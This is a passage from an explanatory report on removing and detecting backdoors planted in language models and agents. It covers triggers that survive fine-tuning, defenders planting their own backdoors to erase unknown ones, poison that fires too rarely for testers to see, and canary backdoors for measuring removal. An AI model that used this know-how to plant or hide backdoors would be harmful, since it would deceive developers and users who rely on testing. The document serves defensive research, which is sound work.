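Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor could also remove another planted during pretraining, but not consistently. They tested Gaperon, a family of open models whose makers had planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the French trigger also removed the German one, and vice versa. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after other kinds were removed. All the triggers planted in these experiments were sequences of three odd words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences, and a trigger in a different form might survive.

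The problem is hardest when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, running 115 experiments on an agent built from Qwen3-8B. The defender first planted a second backdoor, which by itself erased the original about 56% of the time. In some other cases, the original trigger set off the defender's planted action instead of the attacker's. After the defender removed the second backdoor, the original attack's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

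An attacker could make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. The defender's planted backdoor then erased only about 36% of them, although the full procedure still disabled 19 of 21. These are good results for a defender with so little information, but two failures in 21 are too many for a developer who needs a guarantee. The attacker's backdoors here also came from fine-tuning.

### How to tell whether an unknown backdoor has gone

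Researchers can measure whether training has removed a backdoor because they know its trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can only test the model on other inputs. Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned agents 300 ordinary requests for commands after each stage of fine-tuning, and none produced the attacker's command. The agents also performed about as well as clean ones, so a developer could run the same tests on a backdoored agent and find nothing wrong.

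Even a tester who knows the trigger may miss the poison. When the 4-billion-parameter model had trained on 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare-character trigger, the finished agent issued the attacker's command in 0.07% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, a tester would need about 4,300 attempts with the right trigger for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

Inspecting a model's inner layers does not settle whether the poison is gone. Huang and colleagues used a tool that shows which words those layers predict before the model answers. After successful removal, the agent behaved normally when shown the original trigger, but its middle layers still showed signs of detecting it. Detection may be harmless if the harmful action does not follow, so these signs do not prove that the backdoor still works. The researchers also had to show the model the trigger to find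 them.

Bouger and colleagues use an internal measure that compares the changes inside a model with those that directly removing the backdoor would cause. It closely tracks the success of removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it also requires the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a more practical option, in which developers plant harmless backdoors of their own in the pretraining data at several poisoning rates. After the last stage of training, the developer tries each known trigger and counts how many still work. This measures what the vetted data removes in the developer's own model, at its full size and with its real training schedule.

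Suppose a developer plants 20 such backdoors and none survives. If they were a random sample of some population of backdoors, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of that population would survive the same training. Getting the figure below 1% would take about 300 planted backdoors, again with none surviving. But attackers do not choose at random, and one might pick a trigger or behaviour unlike any the developer tried. Finding a surviving backdoor would be more conclusive, because it would prove that the final stage does not remove them all.
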